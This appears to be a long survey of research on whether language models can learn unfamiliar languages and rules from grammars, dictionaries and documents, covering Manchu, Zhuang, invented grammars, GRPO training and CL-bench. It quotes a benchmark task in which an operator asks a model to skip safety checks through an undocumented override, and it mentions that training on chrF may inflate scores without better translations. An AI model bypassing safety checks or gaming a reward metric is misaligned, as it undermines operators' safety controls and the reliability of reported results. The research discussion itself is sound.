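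GPT-4o translated 337 sentences into English as different kinds of help were added to the prompt one at a time. With no help it scored 21.9 chrF. Dictionary entries for the stems raised the score to 31.8, and notes on the suffixes raised it to 32.9. Adding common word combinations and ten similar example sentences raised it to 33.7. With grammar passages added as well, the score was between 33.1 and 33.8, depending on which book the passages came from and whether they included examples. Asking the model to work through the grammar step by step before translating lowered the score slightly.

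Pei and colleagues added the grammar to a prompt that already contained a note on every suffix. For the verb ending "-mbi", for instance, the note gives its grammatical name and an example meaning "he does, is doing, will do". Because these notes already contain grammar, the experiment shows that a longer passage about an ending adds nothing to a one-line note on it, at least for translation into English, where a fluent writer who knows what the words mean can often guess the rest.

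Pei and colleagues also wanted to know how much the models already knew about Manchu. They replaced each vowel with the next vowel and each consonant with the next consonant in the Manchu test sentences, dictionary and examples, so that "amban" became "encep". They left the English unchanged. This substitution preserves the information in the prompt but makes any Manchu learned in training useless. They left the grammar passages out of this test because those passages mix Manchu with English. The table gives chrF scores.

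| Model | Manchu | Manchu in cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 22.0 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 26.6 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 31.0 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | 33.7 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.9 | 32.8 |

The cipher made little difference to the Llama models. Larger ones did much better than smaller ones with or without it, so their advantage can't come from remembering more Manchu. They were better at using the dictionary and the examples. Part of the gap also arose because the smallest model often ignored its instructions and gave no extractable translation. The cipher lowered DeepSeek-V3's score the most, by five points, and Pei and colleagues suspect that its large Chinese training collection included more Manchu.

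Three Manchu experts rated 99 of GPT-4o's translations, three versions of each of 33 sentences, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 29 with no material, 56 with material in cipher and 64 with the same material in ordinary Manchu. The difference between the last two could be due to chance.

Pei and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Marmonier and colleagues, among others, for the cipher method. Schneider and Anastasopoulos group that paper with the one by Aycock and colleagues as work that questions whether current models can really use a reference grammar.

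### Zhuang, one rule at a time

A model can translate most test sentences fairly well without a given grammar rule, so testing whether it can follow that rule requires sentences it would get wrong without it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built such a test for Zhuang, a language of China, in *Read it in Two Steps*. They paired 109 rules from two Chinese books on Zhuang with 608 phrases and sentences, each of which needs its rule for a correct translation.

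Under one rule, an adjective follows its noun. To test this rule, the model must translate "yellow hair", given a word list in which "henj" means yellow and "byoem" means hair. The right answer is "byoem henj". Every test sentence comes with a word list, so vocabulary can't explain any difference between the rows below. The scores are chrF++ for translation from Chinese into Zhuang by two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model.

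| Given along with the word list | 72 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 49.1 | 49.5 |
| A rule chosen at random | 49.3 | 43.6 |
| The right rule | 78.7 | 66.2 |
| Two examples of the rule | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| The right rule and two examples | 91.0 | 80.6 |
| The right rule as code | 86.7 | 76.1 |
| The right rule as code and two examples | 91.6 | 83.4 |

The right rule raised the larger model's score by 30 points and a random rule had no effect, so the model was using what the rule said. The rule also added 11 points for a model that already had two examples. These results are much better evidence of rule-following than anything in the Kalamang experiments. The rule raised the smaller model's score by less, about 17 points, but the examples helped it almost as much as they helped the larger one.

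Zhang and colleagues graded the rules' difficulty by how many operations they involve, such as adding an ending or swapping two words. Harder rules remained difficult to apply: the larger Qwen model scored 65.6 on the easy rules and 34.6 on the hard ones when translating into Chinese. On a separate set of 96 items that each need two rules, it scored 64.0 when translating into Zhuang with one of the rules and 73.9 with both.

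The bigger obstacle was finding the rule. Zhang and colleagues gave the models all 109 rules at once, a text of only about 4,000 tokens, and asked which ones a sentence needed. The larger Qwen model named the right rule about half the time, a Llama model of similar size 23% to 34% of the time, and the small Qwen model 3% to 5% of the time. When they instead asked about each rule separately, with a yes-or-no question, the larger Qwen model identified 85% to 89% of the right rules and the small one 55% to 68%. Most of the small model's trouble had been with searching. A program can do the searching by going through the rules one by one, but this requires 109 questions per sentence.

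If a capable model overlooks half the rules in a 4,000-token text, it will surely overlook many in the 500-page Kalamang grammar. This may be part of why the grammar's explanations helped Gemini so little.

It can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4o was given the relevant Manchu passages and still gained nothing. The sentences probably explain the rest. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with Kalamang, using passages and examples from Visser's grammar. A list of the words in each sentence raised the larger Qwen model's score into Kalamang from 8.6 to 63.8. Adding the passage that explained the relevant grammar raised it further, to 67.3, while adding a random passage did not. The rule helped there too, but much less than the word list.

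Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite each rule as a short piece of code. The adjective rule becomes a function that identifies the adjective and the noun, puts the noun first, and translates the rest. On Zhuang, rules written as code beat rules written in prose by 8 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one. When the prompt also included two examples, the advantage shrank to under a point for the larger model and about three for the smaller. For Kalamang, code improved translation into English by 1.5 points but did not improve translation from English.

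It is unclear how much of this gain comes from using code. The rewriting also turned a description of Zhuang into instructions for translating it, with a comment at the top listing the steps. A linguist's grammar leaves the reader to work out those steps. Rewriting the rules as plain numbered steps might produce much of the same gain.

Zhang and colleagues searched rule by rule and supplied the chosen rules as code. With this method, the larger Qwen model scored 74.3 when translating into Zhuang, compared with 64.2 when its prompt contained all the rules as prose. When translating into Chinese, it scored 55.7 instead of 42.6.

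### Two invented languages and a formal grammar

Petty and colleagues answered Aycock and colleagues in April 2026 by removing the examples. They gave a model the complete grammar of two of their invented languages and asked it to translate a sentence from one into the other. The model had no examples to copy and no earlier knowledge of the languages, so it could succeed only by using the grammar.

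The grammars are of a kind called synchronous context-free grammars. An ordinary context-free grammar is a list of rules for building sentences, each of which replaces a symbol with other symbols or with words. In a synchronous grammar, each rule has two right-hand sides, one for each language, so that applying the rules builds both sentences together. Petty and colleagues illustrate this with five rules for a scrap of English and Japanese:

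1. S → ⟨NP VP, NP VP⟩
2. VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩
3. NP → ⟨I, watashi wa⟩
4. NP → ⟨the box, hako wo⟩
5. VB → ⟨open, akemasu⟩

S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase, VP for a verb phrase and VB for a verb. Rule 1 makes a sentence out of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, in that order in both languages. Rule 2 puts the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese. The last three rules supply words. Starting from S and applying one rule at a time gives a pair of sentences. The small numbers show which noun phrase is which.

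| Rule applied | English side | Japanese side |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | S | S |
| 1 | NP₁ VP | NP₁ VP |
| 2 | NP₁ VB NP₂ | NP₁ NP₂ VB |
| 3, to NP₁ | I VB NP₂ | watashi wa NP₂ VB |
| 5 | I open NP₂ | watashi wa NP₂ akemasu |
| 4, to NP₂ | I open the box | watashi wa hako wo akemasu |

A translator first has to work out which rules built the English sentence. "I" and "the box" are noun phrases by rules 3 and 4, and "open" is a verb by rule 5. "Open the box" is then a verb phrase by rule 2, and "I open the box" is a sentence by rule 1. The right-hand half of each of these rules then gives the Japanese.

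The actual test grammars work the same way but use invented words. One prompt asks for a translation of "sirlob rofxew livhuj", which has subject-verb-object order. The prompt's grammar reverses that order in the translation, so the correct answer is "vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj". A model gets credit only if every word is right and in the right place.

### How the models did

Petty and colleagues tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and three sizes of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. In their main experiment, the first language puts the verb before the object, as English does, and the second puts it after the object, as Japanese does. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each model translated perfectly.

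| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7 | 97.5 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 117 | 97.9 | 94.6 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 837 | 91.2 | 57.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4,037 | 75.0 | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 8,037 | 48.7 | 1.3 | 0 | – |

The Gemma models with four billion and one billion parameters got nothing right at any size they could take in.

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini can translate from a grammar alone when it is small, an ability for which Aycock and colleagues found no evidence. The models' scores fall steeply as the grammar grows, and Petty and colleagues note that a human language would need several thousand rules. They think the models struggle to keep track of many rules and apply them correctly over a long sentence.

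Most of these rules seem to be vocabulary, however. In these grammars every word is a separate rule, like rules 3 to 5 above. The sizes in the table are each 37 more than a round number, so the rules for building sentences probably stayed the same while the dictionary grew from about 20 words to 8,000. GPT-5's mistakes fit this reading. Most often it chose a wrong word from the second language, copied a word from the first without translating it, or left a word out. These look more like failures to find words in a very long list than failures to understand the grammar. The Qwen models similarly failed to find one Zhuang rule among 109.

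Longer sentences also lowered accuracy, though by less. Averaged over all grammar sizes, GPT-5 perfectly translated 95% of sentences with about five words, 75% of those with about 20 and 73% of those with about 36.

The number of rules is at best a rough guide to difficulty. In a separate experiment with the same two word orders, GPT-5 scored 21% with 8,026 rules, less than half its score in the table. In an experiment on verb endings, GPT-5-mini scored 68% with 10,000 rules, compared with 1% with 8,037 rules in the main experiment. Differences that large can't be chance, so something else about the grammars must matter a good deal.

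That experiment on verb endings tested agreement, where a verb changes with its subject, as in "I walk" and "she walks". With 25 rules and no agreement in either language, GPT-5 was almost perfect. When one or both languages had agreement, its score fell to between 40% and 45%. Petty and colleagues conclude that agreement is hard for models, and hardest when only the second language has it. But with 25 rules, GPT-5-mini scored within half a point of GPT-5 in all these conditions, and making the grammar 40 times larger lowered GPT-5's scores by less than ten points. Models that differ so much elsewhere should not fail at the same rate on a grammar of 25 rules, so the cause may lie in the task or the scoring.

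Accuracy was lower in unfamiliar writing systems. With 4,026 rules, GPT-5 got 55% right when the second language used the Latin alphabet, 44% in Cyrillic and 38% in Hebrew letters. Some of the errors were invented words or characters from the wrong alphabet. When Petty and colleagues added the small marks that show vowels in Hebrew, every model scored zero at every grammar size. Without the marks, GPT-5 had been almost perfect with 46 rules. They attribute the drop to the rarity of such text in training. Exact-match scoring may also have contributed, because a computer can store the same marked letter in more than one way.

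Petty and colleagues present their results as an upper limit on one part of the skill. Their languages have no prepositional phrases and little ambiguity, and each word has exactly one counterpart. Their grammar is also written in a precise notation, whereas Visser's is in a linguist's prose. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than a year after the Gemini model that was given Visser's grammar. So the two papers disagree less than they appear to. A stronger model can follow rules already written in a formal notation, while a weaker one got little from rules it had to extract from a book. Neither result shows how well the best models of late 2026 would do with the book.

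### Word order and model size

Changing the word order of the second language made little difference to GPT-5. Petty and colleagues conclude that models can rearrange words as a grammar directs, but their results for the smaller models contradict this. The table gives the percentage of perfect translations with the smallest grammars, which have 46 rules. The first language always uses subject-verb-object order.

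| Order in the second language | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, verb, object | 99.6 | 100 | 89.2 | 37.1 |
| Subject, object, verb | 96.3 | 98.8 | 12.1 | 0 |
| Object, verb, subject | 98.3 | 96.3 | 8.3 | 0 |

GPT-5-nano does well as long as it can replace each word where it stands. When the words also have to move, it nearly always fails, even though about 80% of its translations contain exactly the right words. The Gemma model does the same at a lower level. These smaller models use the grammar as a dictionary and ignore what it says about order. The larger ones use both parts. (The three versions of GPT-5 may differ in training as well as in size.)

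Scores based on overlap barely reflect this failure. In the main experiment, with 57 rules, GPT-5-nano translated fewer than 5% of sentences correctly but still scored 86 on chrF++, while GPT-5 scored nearly 100. On a real language, 86 would look excellent. The Kalamang and Manchu studies relied mainly on scores of this kind, so they are much better at detecting whether a model has learned the words than whether it has learned the grammar.

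## Training models to use a grammar and a dictionary

In most of the experiments so far, researchers varied the prompt and left the model unchanged. They can also train a model to translate using dictionaries and grammars for some languages, then test it on others. If the training helps with a language it didn't include, then using reference material is a separate skill that a model can improve without learning anything about the test language.

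### Practice on French and Latin in cipher

In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) tried this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce prepared answers. They invented languages by enciphering French or Latin. The cipher changed with each item, so vocabulary from one was useless for the next. Each prompt contained dictionary entries and a relevant passage of grammar. They trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the French-based languages only, mostly with worked examples in which reasoning about the grammar came before the answer.

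Training raised the model's average accuracy from 13% to 88% when it translated from English into the French-based languages, but accuracy stayed below 1% when it translated into the Latin-based ones. When the model translated from the Latin-based languages into English, training lowered its accuracy from about 10% to 1% across all kinds of prompt. The model had become very good at applying disguised French grammar but no better at applying a different type of grammar. Marmonier and colleagues suggested training on more varied languages and trying other methods, including a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO.

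*Improving Low-Resource Translation with Dictionary-Guided Fine-Tuning and RL* (Mosquera, Robles and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a very small Qwen model to look words up in a dictionary of Wayuunaiki, an Indigenous language of Colombia and Venezuela. The model scored 18% higher than a supervised model without the dictionary. Training and testing used the same language pair, Spanish and Wayuunaiki, so the result doesn't show whether the model would also look words up when translating another pair.

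### Eleven languages for practice

In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (June 2026), Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues used both varied languages and GRPO to train two small open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

Their prompts are much shorter than a book. Each one briefly describes the language and where people speak it, and gives the sentence to translate. It then provides two dictionary entries for each word, three or five parallel sentences and, where a grammar is available, two excerpts from it. A program picks these by finding the longest series of letters that two pieces of text share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The grammar text averages about 2,800 tokens. The prompt ends with an instruction to reason about the grammar step by step before giving the final translation.

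The training data covered 11 languages or varieties. Four were written varieties of Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, with about 13,900 sentences paired with German. The other seven had about 9,700 sentences paired with English, taken from published grammar books. These seven had no adequate dictionaries, so GPT-5 mini wrote entries based on the books and their examples. No speaker of the languages checked the entries.

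The tests cover new sentences in the four Romansh varieties from training ("seen"), two other Romansh varieties ("related"), and five other languages ("unseen"): Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. "Unseen" means only that the extra training left a language out. Guarani, for example, is scarce in pretraining data but not absent. The paper describes the five as coming from unrelated families, although its own list puts Wolof and Kachin in the same families as two of the training languages. Both families are huge and the relationships distant, so this probably matters little.

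### Scoring a translation against its siblings

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Here the score, or reward, is the chrF of the final translation divided by 100, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If the program can't find a final translation, the reward is zero. The program doesn't directly score the reasoning before the translation.

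GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, turns these rewards into changes to the weights. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it for training models on mathematics. For each prompt, the model writes several translations, eight in this case, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. The program scores each one, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result is called the advantage:

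advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose there are only four attempts, with an average reward of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.187.

| Attempt | Reward | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives no final translation | 0.00 | −0.30 | −1.60 |
| B: guesses most of the words | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C: looks up some of the words | 0.40 | +0.10 | +0.53 |
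| D: looks up more of the words | 0.50 | +0.20 | +1.07 |

Training now makes D more likely, C slightly more likely and A less likely. B has no effect because it is exactly average. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so the reasoning that led to D becomes more likely along with the translation. If looking words up tends to produce better translations, the model will do it more often without being shown how.

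Comparing attempts at the same sentence also accounts for differences in difficulty. A reward of 0.40 may be excellent for a long sentence in Ulwa, a language of Papua New Guinea, but poor for a short one in Romansh. GRPO limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting far from where it started.

For comparison, Šnajdr and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train the same two models on the same kind of prompts to predict the reference translation token by token.

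### Results with the reference material

The scores below are chrF on the 0–1 scale, so 0.346 here equals 34.6 in the earlier tables. The Romansh scores are for translation into German, and the rest are for translation from English.

| | Seen Romansh | Related Romansh | Kalamang | Average of five unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no extra training | 0.341 | 0.320 | 0.256 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, supervised | 0.602 | 0.546 | 0.286 | 0.09 |
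| Qwen, reinforcement | 0.516 | 0.479 | 0.346 | 0.27 |
| Llama, no extra training | 0.301 | 0.286 | 0.201 | 0.14 |
| Llama, supervised | 0.558 | 0.497 | 0.244 | 0.09 |
| Llama, reinforcement | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.301 | 0.24 |

Supervised training is clearly better for Romansh, including the two varieties left out of training. Reinforcement learning is better for all five unseen languages, with both models. Each of these tests has only 100 sentences, so chance would typically move a score by about 0.02, by the estimate from the GPT-4.1 study. The gains over the original models on Kalamang are larger, at 0.09 and 0.10.

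The supervised models' average of 0.09 includes a score of 0.013 for Qwen on Kachin, which is less than a random string of letters would probably earn. The same model scored 0.183 with no reference material. Ignoring the dictionary would not lower the score that far, so something had probably gone wrong with the model's output. Perhaps it was in the wrong language, but the paper's sample translations are all from Kalamang and don't show what happened. Kalamang is therefore the fairer comparison. Supervised training helped there, but only about a third as much as reinforcement learning did for Qwen and less than half as much for Llama.

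### Taking the material away

A model could score better with the reference material because it has learned to use that material, or because it has learned something about the languages. To distinguish between these explanations, Šnajdr and colleagues repeated the tests with prompts that contained only a description of the language and the sentence to translate.

| No reference material | Seen Romansh | Related Romansh | Kalamang | Average of five unseen |
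|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no extra training | 0.215 | 0.241 | 0.147 | 0.13 |
| Qwen, supervised | 0.464 | 0.424 | 0.136 | 0.14 |
| Qwen, reinforcement | 0.305 | 0.369 | 0.169 | 0.12 |
| Llama, no extra training | 0.222 | 0.204 | 0.149 | 0.07 |
| Llama, supervised | 0.441 | 0.383 | 0.123 | 0.08 |
| Llama, reinforcement | 0.347 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.12 |

When Qwen was given dictionary entries, sentences and grammar excerpts, reinforcement learning raised its average score on the five unseen languages from 0.18 to 0.27. Without that material, training did not improve its score. The material added about 0.05 to the original model's score and 0.15 to the trained model's. Training improved Llama a little even without the material, but the gain from the material still grew, from 0.07 to 0.12.

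The results in the Romansh columns are less clear-cut. The supervised models kept most of their ability in Romansh without the material, so they had stored a good deal of the language in their weights. But the reinforcement-trained models had also learned some Romansh, and without the material they beat the original models by 0.09 to 0.13. Reinforcement learning therefore teaches some of the subject being practiced as well as the skill of using documents.

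Most of Qwen3-4B-Base's gain came from practising with the dictionary and the other documents. The model had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, so it might have improved simply by learning to finish with a readable answer. To test this, the researchers gave one copy reinforcement learning without reference material in the prompts, then supplied the material in the test. That copy scored 0.28 on translation into Kalamang, compared with 0.256 for the original model and 0.35 for the copy that had practised with the material.

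### What the models learned to use

Šnajdr and colleagues then trained and tested new copies of Qwen with one kind of material missing each time.

| Material in training and test | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, sentences and grammar | 0.346 | 0.384 |
| No grammar | 0.332 | 0.382 |
| No parallel sentences | 0.273 | 0.293 |
| No dictionary | 0.263 | 0.315 |
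| None | 0.170 | 0.197 |

Leaving out the dictionary or the parallel sentences lowered scores by between 0.07 and 0.09. Leaving out the grammar lowered them by at most 0.015, which could easily be chance. So the training taught the model to use word lists and examples, but there is little sign that it taught the model to use grammatical explanations. Aycock and colleagues found the same for a model without such training. However, this experiment is a weak test of explanations, because the program chose grammar passages by the letters they shared with the sentence, and a passage can share letters with a sentence without explaining its grammar.

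Some of the researchers behind the Manchu study tested grammar more directly in *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), published the same month. They tested translation into English from Xibe, a close relative of Manchu, and Chintang, a language of Nepal. Linguists had already marked up the structure of the sentences, and a program used this markup to write a step-by-step analysis of each sentence, with the relevant grammar rule at each step. The model only had to fill in the meanings. Qwen3-8B scored 0.208 on Chintang when the prompt contained dictionary entries and a plain list of the right rules, and 0.312 when the analysis replaced the list.

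Pei and colleagues then tried to train models to write the analysis themselves. Supervised training brought Qwen3-8B to 0.251, and adding GRPO brought it to 0.255. The trained models reproduced the layout of an analysis but often misread the sentence's structure or chose the wrong meaning of a word. Pei and colleagues note that their GRPO runs were small, with as few as four attempts per prompt, so larger runs might do better. So far, reinforcement learning has made small models better at using a dictionary and examples, but it has proved much harder to teach them to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar sentence.

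### Is it the method or the practice material?

*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* presents its results as a contrast between a method that fits the training languages and one that generalises. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) had earlier drawn the same contrast between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) in games with rules and visual navigation. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the supervised models in that work were not trained on long worked reasoning.

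The same objection applies to the translation experiment. The supervised models saw only finished translations, while the reinforcement-trained models practised reasoning about the dictionary and the examples eight times for each prompt. The supervised runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, which tends to change a model more.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues showed how much such differences can matter. They trained Qwen models on mathematics problems and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. With one correct solution per problem, supervised training generalised less well than reinforcement learning. When supervised training used as many sampled solutions as reinforcement learning had, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it generalised about as well. With the best mixture of solutions it generalised better, although 90%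 of that mixture came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning.

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for translation, which would mean fine-tuning a fresh model on the reinforcement-trained model's best attempts, including their reasoning. Without that test, the results show that reinforcement learning works better than training on reference translations alone, but not that supervised training can't teach a model to use a dictionary.

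### How good the translations are

Training made a small model much better at this task, but its translations are still not good. The best Kalamang score, 0.346 for translation from English, is far below the 0.58 that GPT-4.1 reached with the whole book and no special training. The average for the five unseen languages, 0.27, is not much higher than the scores of GPT-4.1's Kanuri translations, which native speakers found unnatural.

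The researchers also used chrF as both the reward and the test score. Training a model on a score may raise the score without improving the translation, and chrF, which weights recall more heavily than precision, could favour long answers full of likely-looking words. Pei and colleagues found that after supervised training on Xibe, one of Google's small Gemma models rose from 0.16 to 0.24 on chrF, while another AI model's rating of how well it conveyed the meaning fell from 40 to 24 out of 100.

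Šnajdr and colleagues had no human judges, but they print two examples of translation into English. In one, the reference translation is "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." The reinforcement-trained model wrote "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold", and the supervised model wrote "Rustam wants to wash his hands". The difference in meaning is real, but two chosen examples are weak evidence.

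### A skill separate from the subject

Qwen's scores on the five unseen languages matter most for anyone who filters training data. On average, they rose by half with reference material but did not rise without it, so a closed-book test would not have shown the change. If a developer removes a subject from pretraining and later trains the model to work from documents on other subjects, the model could become better at learning the missing subject from a prompt without knowing any more about it beforehand.

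It is less certain how well the skill transfers to other tasks, because the training and the test here were both translation with the same prompt layout. There is some evidence from other tasks. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) trained models to pay closer attention to their context during programming work, and their scores also rose on LongBench v2, the general test of reading long documents. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), training on altered public documents raised a model's score on CL-bench from 13.7% to 24.6%, while its scores on tests of knowledge barely changed. Most of the CL-bench gain came from supervised training on worked reasoning.

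## Learning new rules and facts from long professional documents

Most people who give a model a long document want it to apply a policy, follow a manual or interpret some data. CL-bench tests this kind of work on subjects from law to game rules. Dou and colleagues at Fudan University and the Chinese company Tencent released it in February 2026.

Dou and colleagues test what they call "context learning". They distinguish it from in-context learning, by which they mean only picking up a task's format or a simple pattern from a few examples. A model that sees three product reviews marked positive or negative, and then marks a fourth, could already tell praise from complaint and has learned what kind of answer to give. Context learning involves knowledge that is new to the model, which brings only its ability to reason. The distinction isn't sharp, since the Kalamang sentence pairs are worked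 examples that also supply new vocabulary.

### Making the documents unfamiliar

Subject experts wrote the benchmark, spending about 20 hours on each set of documents and its tasks. They used invented, altered and obscure material, including a programming language with its own syntax, mathematical definitions and historical events that they changed, and new product manuals.

| Kind of material | Example of a task | Document sets | Tasks | Criteria per task | Average prompt (tokens) |
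|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Decide a case under a fictional country's law | 190 | 663 | 16.7 | 8,300 |
| Systems of rules | Play a new game from its rulebook | 140 | 566 | 14.6 | 12,200 |
| Procedures | Find a fault using a product manual | 100 | 471 | 20.1 | 8,500 |
| Data and simulations | Find a law in experimental results | 70 | 199 | 13.7 | 16,700 |
| *All* | | *500* | *1,899* | *16.6* | *10,400* |

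The longest prompt has 65,000 tokens, but most are much shorter. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) gives the median length of the documents as 20,000 characters, or 5,000 to 6,000 tokens, which is a small fraction of the length of the Kalamang grammar. About half the tasks come in sequences, where later tasks depend on the answers to earlier ones.

The AllSpark Team's *Learning to Learn from Context* classed 277 of *CL-bench*'s 500 document sets as public documents, 36 as altered public documents and 184 as fictional, with three unclear. This count is rough and unofficial, but it suggests that models could have seen more than half the material in training. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page is therefore probably too strong in describing the knowledge as "deliberately chosen to be absent from pretraining".

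A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every one of its criteria, so a model could remember much of a document and still score close to zero. GPT-5.1's closed-book score of 0.9% on 1,000 tasks therefore doesn't rule out that it remembered much of the documents.

Altered documents also conflict with what a model learned in training. Dou and colleagues wanted to test whether models follow the document in such cases. But the AllSpark Team counted only 7% of CL-bench's document sets as altered public ones, and the published scores combine them with the rest, so a low score is weak evidence that a model relied on its training instead of the document. Invented material can create the same conflict, for example when a fictional legal system differs from real law.

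### A drone delivery

One document set describes the software that controls the delivery drones of a company called SkyNet Logistics. It lists the functions an operator can use for navigation, cargo and safety. One of them, Safety_request_airspace(), is mandatory for a legal flight. The model's instructions are to turn operators' requests into code using only documented functions, to refuse unsafe requests, and to offer a safe alternative.

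An operator then asks for drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous cargo to Sector 4 in gusting wind. The operator also demands that the model skip the safety checks by calling force_launch_override(), a function that isn't in the documentation.

Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the made-up function, but its alternative left out the mandatory airspace request, even though its explanation mentioned a related error code. It also did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four criteria, so it scored zero.

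Dou and colleagues conclude that models can check a document for violations but struggle to use it for a complex task. The missing airspace request is an example of that difficulty. The missing drone number is a different kind of error, because the operator had supplied the number in the request, and a model could omit it even after learning the software perfectly.

### The first scores and errors

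Dou and colleagues ran ten models, all with extended reasoning, three times on every task. The table's first two columns give the percentage of tasks solved. The other three give the percentage of failures in which the model ignored relevant material, misapplied it, or broke a formatting instruction. A failure can count in more than one of these three columns.

| Model | All tasks | Data and simulations | Ignored | Misapplied | Format |
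|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 18.1 | 55.3 | 61.5 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 15.1 | 56.0 | 66.0 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 11.7 | 59.3 | 65.4 | 33.9 |
| o3 | 17.8 | 13.7 | 59.7 | 65.1 | 33.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6 | 12.6 | 58.8 | 65.8 | 36.0 |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2 | 8.9 | 60.3 | 65.6 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 10.1 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1 | 9.0 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 39.6 |
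| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 66.3 | 63.0 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 66.1 | 60.0 | 38.4 |

Higher-scoring models tended to ignore less of the material, with Gemini 3 Pro as the main exception. Misapplication made up 60% to 66% of failures for every model. Dou and colleagues infer that stronger models are better at noticing what a document contains but still struggle to interpret and apply it.

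These are shares of failures, though, and the stronger models failed less often. GPT-5.1, the stronger model, ignored material in about 42% of all its answers and misapplied it in 47%, compared with 57% and 52% for DeepSeek V3.2. Its advantage was about three times as large for ignoring material as for misapplying it.

Scores fell steeply as documents got longer. Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks when the documents had fewer than 4,000 tokens, and 5% to 10% when they had more than 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on these longest documents, solving 16.2%. The long and short documents have different tasks, so some of the fall may be due to harder questions.

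More reasoning helped a little. GPT-5.1 rose from 21.2% at its lowest reasoning effort setting to 23.7% at its highest, and Kimi K2 gained 5.7 points, the most of any model. GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing on several kinds of task and did worse on some. The benefit tended to be larger with longer documents.

The models solved only about 12% of the tasks on data and simulations, roughly six points below the other three categories. Dou and colleagues attribute this to the difference between working out an unstated rule and applying a stated one. The results within the category don't fit that explanation well. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks on experimental data, above its benchmark average, but only 16.8% of those on observational data. Most models scored below 11% on simulations, which often require a model to act within given rules rather than discover new ones. The category also has the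 longest prompts.

How a task uses the material can affect a model's score more than the task's subject does. Every model solved at least 29% of the tasks that involved finding and applying legal provisions. Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 points lower on tasks that involved weighing evidence and giving legal advice.

### What a zero can hide

Another task gives the position of an electron at successive moments as it spirals through a magnetic field, and asks for the angle at which it entered. GPT-5.2 divided the distances covered in the first time step by the time taken. This gave a speed of 8.91 million metres per second along the field and 4.54 million across it. The angle is then

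θ = arctan(4.54 / 8.91) = 27.0°

which is correct. The answer still scored zero, because it didn't justify the assumption that the field pointed along the z-axis and didn't state the units of the position columns. (It did give the speeds in metres per second, which implies the units.) There was also little to learn here in the first place. The formula is standard physics, and only the measurements and the instructions for laying out the answer were new.

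Under all-or-nothing grading, missing even a small share of the criteria lowers a model's score sharply. If a model met each criterion with probability p, independently of the others, it would solve a task with n criteria with probability pⁿ. With 17 criteria per task, a model would solve 84% of tasks if it met 99% of the criteria, 42% if it met 95%, and 17% if it met 90%. The average score in February was about 17%. Real criteria aren't independent, since one misunderstanding can make a model miss several at once, so the models probably met fewer than 90% of them.

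In results collected on Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)* page, six systems built on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved between 12% and 26% of the tasks but met between 51% and 63% of the criteria. The solve rates are all even whole percentages, which suggests a sample of only about 50 tasks, but the gap between tasks solved and criteria met is far too wide to be chance.

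Partial marks would instead overstate learning, because a model can meet some criteria, such as answering in bullet points or not inventing facts, without learning anything from the document. A better measure would be the share of criteria met with the document minus the share met without it, though a reasoning mistake would still count as a failure to learn.

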